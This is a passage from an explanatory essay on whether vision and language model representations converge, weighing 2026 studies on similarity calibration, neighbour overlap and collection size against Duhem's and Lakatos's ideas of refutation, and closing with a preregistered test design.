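where $N_f$ and $N_g$ are the sizes of a language model and a vision model, and the other symbols on the right are constants to fit. Another possibility is that the less capable model limits the score, so that similarity depends only on whichever term is larger. The two equations make different predictions about a small vision model paired with ever larger language models. Under the first, the score keeps rising, though by less each time. Under the second, it stops rising once the vision model becomes the weaker partner. Researchers could fit both to models with up to 10 billion parameters and see which one better predicts the scores of models with 70 billion.

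## What has counted as refutation, and what a fair test requires

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that no experiment can test a hypothesis in isolation. One of his examples was Newton's theory that light is a stream of particles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water, and many physicists concluded that it is not made of particles. Duhem replied that the prediction had also depended on Newton's assumptions about the forces between water and light, so the experiment showed only that the particle hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions was wrong.

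Four studies from 2026 disputed the evidence that vision and language models converge. They used many of the same models and the same Wikipedia images and captions, and they rarely questioned one another's measurements. Duhem's point applies to their dispute because they disagreed about the auxiliary assumptions that connect a similarity score to the hypothesis, such as where the score's zero point lies, how many inputs to compare and which layers to use.

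### The zero point of a similarity score

Gröger and colleagues compared 12 language models with 17 vision models (204 pairs) on the 1,024 captioned images from the original PRH study. They questioned whether equal raw scores mean equal similarity, because the CKA expected by chance rises with model width. Searching all pairs of layers for the best match also gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck. In a simulation with random vectors, the best CKA was higher between 128-layer models than between two-layer models.

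Their calibration has four steps:

1. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random partner, and recompute the score for every pair of layers.
2. Keep the highest of these scores, as the original study did with the real captions.
3. Repeat this many times, and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the results exceed.
4. Rescale the real score $s$ so that $\tau$ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

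$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.38 with a threshold of 0.18 becomes 0.20/0.82, or about 0.24.

Calibration reduced CKA's correlation with the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the Aristotelian hypothesis covers which items are neighbours but not how close they are. The pattern was similar for video and text, although neighbour overlap rose clearly only with the two largest video models. Gröger and colleagues suggest that the smaller video models limit the score.

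They accurately describe this hypothesis as a refinement of the PRH, not a refutation. Calibration removed much of the evidence that distances converge, but it did not provide evidence against convergence. A correlation of 0.45 is also well above zero.

### How calibration can reverse a trend

Shi and colleagues replied that the calibration itself could have removed the trend. They prove that the average CKA under random pairing is

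$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}{m-1},$$

where $m$ is the number of inputs and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the effective dimensions of the two layers, meaning roughly how many directions their vectors spread over. With 1,024 inputs, two layers with an effective dimension of 100 have a chance level of 0.098, and two with 200 have a chance level of 0.196. The threshold for the best pair of layers lies just above the highest chance level among all pairs. If that level grows faster with model size than the real score does, the calibrated score falls while the raw score rises.

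They tested this on four families of language models, comparing each with the same 17 vision models. They measured each size trend as a rank correlation, which is 1 if the score rises at every step in size and −1 if it falls at every step, and averaged it over the vision models. The last column uses debiased CKA, whose chance level is zero.

| Family | Sizes | Best layers, raw | Best layers, calibrated | Middle layers, calibrated | Last layers, calibrated | Best layers, debiased |
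|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5 | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3 | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 | −0.38 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Pythia | 7 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Calibration changed LLaMA-1's trend from 0.68 to −0.85. Between the models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, the raw score rose by 0.014 and the threshold by 0.033. In BLOOMZ, the highest chance levels were mostly in the first two layers of the language model, while most of the best real scores came from the last tenth of its layers. The procedure therefore subtracted the chance level of one layer from the score of another. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, the calibrated trend in CKA was positive in all four families.

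These results reopen the question of whether distances converge, but they don't settle it in the PRH's favour. The debiased score for LLaMA-1's best layers fell with size even before calibration, so at least part of the raw rise there was probably an artefact, as Gröger and colleagues suspected. Two of the families have only three sizes, too few to rule out chance. Shi and colleagues also failed to reproduce the large drop in the pooled correlation. Over their 187 pairs, calibration lowered it from 0.50 to 0.40 for CKA and left it at 0.51 for neighbour overlap, but the difference between the two measures is too uncertain to establish even its direction. Their set lacked the largest LLaMA model, and they could not identify why the large drop did not reproduce.

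Whether to cut off extreme values is a simpler choice, but it had an even larger effect. When Shi and colleagues cut them off, as in the original PRH study, the trend for BLOOMZ's middle layers, after subtracting chance, was 0.70 in CKA and 0.84 in neighbour overlap. Without this step, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. Because neighbour overlap reversed too, the Aristotelian hypothesis is as vulnerable to this problem as the PRH.

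Cutting off extreme values may well be justified. CKA exceeded chance by 0.113 to 0.130 with this step but by only 0.007 to 0.014 without it, perhaps because a few huge coordinates dominate the vectors and hide everything else. The step would be better justified by cutting off the extreme values inside a working language model and checking whether it still predicts text well, and shouldn't be justified by the rising trend it produces. If the model's predictions became much worse, the discarded values would be part of what it represents.

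### From a thousand inputs to fifteen million

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions whether 1,024 inputs are enough to test for convergence. In a small collection, two models may both match a car with the same other car because nothing closer is available. In a larger one, the vision model may match it with a car in the same pose, while the language model matches it with a caption about the same make.

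They kept the 1,024 original images and captions and searched for their neighbours in larger and larger collections. For DINOv2 and a language model with 3 billion parameters, overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 inputs to 0.008 with 15 million. Overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

Several controls address the obvious auxiliary assumptions. Two language models compared on the same captions kept a nearest-neighbour overlap of about 0.6 as the collection grew to a million inputs, so large collections don't lower every score. Choosing the best layers again at each size did not change the pattern, and neither did using other models. New captions of about 500 words raised the scores but did not stop them from falling at larger sizes.

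Shi and colleagues found a similar fall on another set of captioned photographs. The median overlap for vision and language models went from 0.091 with 256 inputs to 0.0085 with 16,384. The chance level, $k/(m-1)$, falls too. Dividing each score by it gives

$$\frac{0.091}{10/255} \approx 2.3, \qquad \frac{0.0085}{10/16{,}383} \approx 13.9 .$$

The overlap fell by a factor of more than ten, but its ratio to chance rose from about 2 to about 14. The table adds another correction, which subtracts chance from the overlap and divides the result by the largest possible excess over chance.

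| Study | Inputs | Overlap, $k=10$ | Chance | Multiple of chance | Excess as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 256 | 0.091 | 0.039 | 2.3 | 0.054 |
| Shi and colleagues | 16,384 | 0.0085 | 0.00061 | 13.9 | 0.008 |
| Koepke and colleagues | 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.0098 | 13.8 | 0.126 |
| Koepke and colleagues | 15 million | 0.008 | 0.0000007 | about 12,000 | 0.008 |

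The two corrections for chance therefore give opposite trends. Koepke and colleagues do not rely on the ratio of observed overlap to chance overlap, which they put at about 800 for 15 million inputs, although that figure fits a collection of one million. They argue that identical representations would have the same neighbours at every scale, so an overlap of 1% shows only partial agreement, however unlikely it is to occur by chance.

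The multiple is still informative. Suppose two models sort inputs into the same $C$ equal groups but disagree completely about the order within each group. An input's ten nearest neighbours in each model are then effectively a random draw from its group of $m/C$ inputs, so the overlap is about $10C/m$, or $C$ times chance. Once the groups are larger than ten, the multiple stays at $C$ as the number of inputs grows. A rise from 2.3 to 13.9 therefore suggests that the models agree about some distinctions too fine to test with 256 inputs. At 15 million inputs, the multiple is less informative because most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates, such as two crops of one photograph.

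When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, at 1% of the inputs, overlap stayed roughly constant. Shi and colleagues conclude that overlap falls at $k=10$ at least partly because the test uses a finer scale as the collection grows. But vision and language models still agree less at that finer scale. In the same data, ten times as many inputs cut the overlap between them to about a quarter, while overlap between language models that differed only in their random seeds hardly fell.

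Low overlap at a fine scale counts against the claim that today's vision and language models already share a detailed representation. But the PRH claims that they are converging, so whether agreement rises with model size matters more. Koepke and colleagues found that stronger language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 when the comparison used each input's ten nearest neighbours among a million, but still did when it used the nearest 1%. Scores near zero can hide a proportional rise, so the flat trend at ten neighbours is weaker evidence against convergence than it looks. Even so, the evidence for a rising trend is limited to coarse neighbourhoods.

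The measured overlap also depends on the choice of layer. Shi and colleagues took vectors from the middle of each vision model. In a later exploratory check, using the last layer instead raised the median overlap with language models from 0.043 to 0.144 on 1,024 inputs, but the overlap still fell as the collection grew.

### Missing information and unequal numbers of captions

Huh and colleagues had suggested that the score is limited because captions leave out some of what images show. Koepke and colleagues tested this by comparing vision and language models on ImageNet photographs with captions of increasing length. Longer captions raised agreement, but the gains stopped between 100 and 250 words. At that point, agreement between vision and language models reached 83 to 92% of the agreement between pairs of vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58% when measured by the rank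 correlation of all distances.

The gap between vision and language models widens when the comparison includes directions in which each model's vectors vary less. The rank correlation between a vision and a language model was 0.75 with only the top three directions and 0.55 with all of them. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept agreeing when the extra directions were included, so those directions weren't noise. Missing information is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though one captioning model wrote the long captions, and its 500-word descriptions may omit the same things every time.

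A second test dropped the assumption that each image has exactly one caption. Koepke and colleagues used a data set with 11 generated captions for each real image, and another with 12 generated images for each text. They added the extra items to one side only. An image's nearest neighbours might then be other images made from the same text, while the text's nearest neighbours had to be different texts. The overlap between the two sets of neighbours fell, even when they counted any item from the right source as a match. When they let the number of neighbours vary with how crowded the surroundings were, the score stayed stable. They rightly blame the measure rather than the models, because the same two models had lost agreement only when one side of the comparison became more crowded.

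### Newer language models

A forecast for models that did not exist in 2024 is closer to a real test of the PRH. Koepke and colleagues evaluated 55 language models, including recent ones. They fitted a line to the original models, relating each model's ability to its overlap with DINOv2, and checked whether the line predicted the overlap scores of models stronger than the best original one.

The predictions were scored with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than using the new models' average. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, $R^2$ ranged from −1.75 to −0.58, so the line's total squared error was 1.6 to 2.8 times that from using the average. The new models' overlap appeared to level off. Leaving out models with extra training after the initial text prediction didn't improve the predictions. On two measures closer to predicting ordinary text,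 HellaSwag and Wikitext, $R^2$ was 0.30 and 0.49, so the old trend partly continued.

A defender could say that reasoning tests are the wrong measure of ability, but Huh and colleagues used one of the four, the mathematics test GSM8K, as evidence. A second defence is that the vision model stayed the same while the language models improved. The levelling off appeared with DINOv2 models of four sizes, which weakens this defence but does not rule it out, because nobody improved the vision and language models together. The captions may also have been too poor, since *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* found that the trend persists with better ones. On the original captions, the extrapolation failed, and the remaining dispute is over which assumption was wrong.

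The convergence prediction also failed in a test on 1,000 sound recordings, where better language models did not agree more with an audio model, even about coarse neighbourhoods. Koepke and colleagues suggest that the short captions are responsible. They tested a similar explanation for images, and longer audio captions would test this one.

### Shared links without shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* accepts the calibration but rejects the conclusion that only local structure converges. It argues that neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so either difference could explain the weaker trend in CKA.

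To separate them, the paper compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. Two models score highly if their trees contain the same links, whatever the lengths. All 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than chance, and the score generally rose with model size. The paper then adds a penalty for different lengths. If a shared link has length $d_X$ in one model and $d_Y$ in the other, after correcting for overall scale, it counts as

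$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X - \log d_Y|}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\tau$ sets the tolerance and is unrelated to the calibration threshold. A 10% difference in length gives a weight of 0.91 when $\tau$ is 1, 0.39 when it is 0.1, and almost nothing when it is 0.01.

The same penalty can also be applied to neighbours. At $\tau = 0.1$, calibrated scores fell to 39% of their unpenalised level for neighbours and 35% for trees. At 0.01, both were below 6%. A stricter penalty can only lower the raw score, so a fall is inevitable, but the rise with model size also flattened at both scales, which is more important. The same pattern appeared in 143 pairs of video and language models. At the strictest settings, two language models given identical captions would also lose much of their score, so agreement within one modality is the right standard for judging the loss.

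Shi and colleagues question whether the trees measure global structure. Every tree must contain the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If the apple's nearest neighbour is the orange, swapping in the apple–orange link would always shorten a tree that lacked it. On their models, about 88% of the links that two trees shared were nearest-neighbour links. This explains why the tree score and neighbour overlap correlated at 0.97 in the original paper.

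The evidence about global structure comes from the other shared links. Models shared more of these than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish a trend with model size. At the last layer of BLOOMZ, the trend was 0.57, with a corrected p-value of 0.23. With five models, this result is compatible with either no trend or a strong one. Convergence in global links is therefore unproven, but the reply provides no evidence against it.

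### New predictions and protective revisions

The philosopher Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists can always save a hypothesis by changing an auxiliary assumption, but denied that all such changes are equally good. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he described research programmes as having a "hard core" of central ideas surrounded by a "protective belt" of assumptions that researchers may revise. He called a programme progressive if its revisions predict new facts and some of the predictions succeed, and degenerating if its revisions only accommodate known results.

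By this standard, the Aristotelian hypothesis is a mixed case. It drops the claim about distances after that claim lost its support, which protects the remaining claim about neighbours. It also implies that the trend in neighbours should appear in other modalities, which the video results partly support. But the suggestion that small video models limit the score came after the flat results, so it needs its own test.

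The larger collections are a harder case for the Aristotelian hypothesis, which doesn't specify a scale. A natural reading is that closer neighbours should converge as well, but Koepke and colleagues found no such trend among a million inputs. Limiting the hypothesis to the nearest 1% now would only protect it, unless the limit leads to a new forecast, such as the size at which language models begin to agree more with vision models about the nearest 0.1%.

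Most of the spanning-tree result follows from what was already known about nearest neighbours, so it adds little about global structure. Koepke and colleagues propose a rival to the PRH, in which vision and language share broad categories but organise the details differently. Evidence that better models were beginning to agree on details would count against this rival, which makes it easier to falsify than the vaguer versions of the PRH.

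Shi and colleagues made the clearest new predictions. They used only the effective dimensions of LLaMA-1's layers to predict that calibration would lower LLaMA-1's trend, and did so before computing any similarity score for the two larger models. They also predicted that overlap at a fixed percentage of neighbours would stay stable for sentence encoders, which are text models trained to produce one vector for a whole sentence. Both predictions succeeded, but they concern how similarity scores behave and would hold whether or not networks are converging on a model of reality. The 2026 work has been progressive about measurement, though none of the four studies drew a new, successful prediction from the PRH's central claim.

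### Predictions recorded in advance

An experiment is preregistered if the researchers record their predictions, settings and decision rules before running it. This stops them from choosing, after seeing the data, which assumption to blame. Shi and colleagues preregistered many of their experiments and published a list of outcomes, including the failures. They also recorded forecasts for three families of language models before computing scores for the new models. The table gives a selection.

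| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| In LLaMA-1, calibration lowers the best-layer CKA trend by at least 0.10 | Held: it fell from 0.68 to −0.85 |
| In LLaMA-1, calibrating every pair of layers before choosing the best keeps the trend positive | Failed: it became −0.88 |
| In Pythia, calibration lowers the trend by at least 0.10 | Not confirmed: it went from 0.93 to 0.89 |
| With sentence encoders, overlap stays stable at a fixed percentage of neighbours | Held for all 15 pairs |
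| How fast a sentence encoder's overlap falls depends on how high it is | Undecided: the rival predictions were too close together |
| A formula for overlap in larger collections beats two simple rivals | Not run: every version failed a preliminary check |

The Pythia result shows how a failed prediction can be informative when researchers measure the auxiliary assumptions separately. Under the theory, calibration reverses a trend only if the chance level grows faster than the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score grew by 0.024 with each doubling in size and the threshold by only 0.0063, so the condition wasn't met. This explanation would be weak if the missing drop were the only evidence for it, but the threshold forecasts were also accurate. Combined with the raw scores, they predicted the order of two models after calibration in 352 of 357 comparisons, all correctly. Shi and colleagues acknowledge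 that the reversal needs a confirmatory test in a model family that meets the condition.

Other entries show that a rule fixed in advance can still be a bad one. One experiment tested whether the width of the models caused the trend in CKA. Its rule gave the verdict "genuine global loss", although the trend was still 0.70 in the middle layers and 0.92 in the last. The experiment had shown only that width did not drive the trend, and Shi and colleagues report that the verdict's name was false. In another case, a prediction about linear autoencoders failed partly because of a check that had only a 46% chance of succeeding even if the prediction was true. Shi and colleagues had calculated this chance beforehand, and they still list the prediction as falsified.

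They also list twelve departures from their plans and seven mistakes in the design of later experiments. One mistake was to extend a theorem about distances so that it also covered neighbours. The resulting prediction failed when the neighbours of trained networks agreed, but this counted against the extension, not the theorem. Readers can check that judgement because the theorem and the prediction were both on record.

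Besides setting a prediction and a date, researchers planning a test should calculate how often it would succeed if the hypothesis were true and how often if it were false. They should also define an undecided result, and word each verdict so that they claim no more than the measurement can show.

### A complete test

The following test applies these lessons together to the claim that, as language models grow, they tend to share more nearest neighbours with vision models never trained on text.

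The criterion uses 10,240 photographs, each with a caption of about 250 words. Vectors come from the last layer of each vision model and the middle layer of each language model, with extreme values cut off and all vectors scaled to the same length. The test measures neighbour overlap with $k = 100$ (the nearest 1%) and $k = 10$ (the nearest 0.1%), then subtracts the chance levels of 0.0098 and 0.00098 respectively.

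A fair test could use 20 families of language models, each with one model of 100 million parameters and one of a billion, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Each family would have its own source of text, with no documents in common, and half the families would use designs other than the transformer. Researchers would compare every model with the same three vision models and average the scores. The training would take about $2.4\times10^{21}$ operations, roughly 1/250 of the number used to train Chinchilla.

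The forecast is that the average overlap will rise from the small model to the large one by at least 0.02 at the 1% scale and at least 0.005 at the 0.1% scale.

At each scale, the forecast is rejected if the whole 95% confidence interval for the average rise over the 20 families lies below the minimum rise, and accepted if the whole interval lies above it. Otherwise the result is undecided. If a pilot study shows that the rise varies between families with a standard deviation of 0.02 at the 1% scale, the interval will extend about 0.009 on either side of the average. With an interval of that width, the rule wrongly rejects the forecast at most 2.5% of the time if the true rise is 0.02 or more, and rejects it about 99% of the time if there is no rise.

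The plan also needs a separate check for each important auxiliary assumption:

- Captions: people must match at least 95% of a sample of captions to the right photograph among a thousand.
- Training: each large model must predict unseen text better than its small partner.
- Detection: the researchers create artificial models by adding noise to a vision model's vectors, with a known difference in overlap of 0.02, and the analysis must recover it. Shi and colleagues used a similar control when they applied a known distortion to a trained network's kernel and confirmed that their analysis detected it.
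- Processing: the direction of the trend must be the same without cutting off extreme values, and at one other layer named in advance.
- Photographs: a second set from a different source must give the same verdict.

The researchers would agree on the meaning of each outcome before training anything:

| Outcome | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| All checks pass, and the rule rejects the forecast at both scales | The hypothesis |
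| All checks pass, and the rule accepts the forecast at 1% but rejects it at 0.1% | The claim that fine neighbourhoods converge, but not the claim about coarse ones |
| People can't match the captions | The assumption that the captions carry enough information |
| Large models predict text no better than small ones | The assumption that training made use of the extra size |
| The analysis misses the artificial difference | The assumption that the procedure can detect a rise |
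| The trend changes direction with the processing or the layer | The assumption that the chosen vectors stand for what the model represents |
| The two sets of photographs give different verdicts | The assumption that the photographs are typical |
| All checks pass, but an interval includes the minimum rise | Neither, at that scale |
| All checks pass, and the rule accepts the forecast at both scales | Neither; the hypothesis has survived a test it could have failed |

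Duhem's problem remains, because each check has assumptions of its own. For instance, people might match captions to photographs using details that no language model represents. But a defender who wants to blame the captions after they have passed the check must say what is wrong with them and how to test for it.

If the hypothesis is rejected, its defenders will most likely object that a billion parameters are too few. The plan should therefore state whether the hypothesis covers models of this size, and its defenders should sign the plan or name a different range. If they later move the range to between 10 and 100 billion parameters, Lakatos's standard allows them to keep the hypothesis, but they earn credit for the change only if they predict the rise for those models before anyone measures it.
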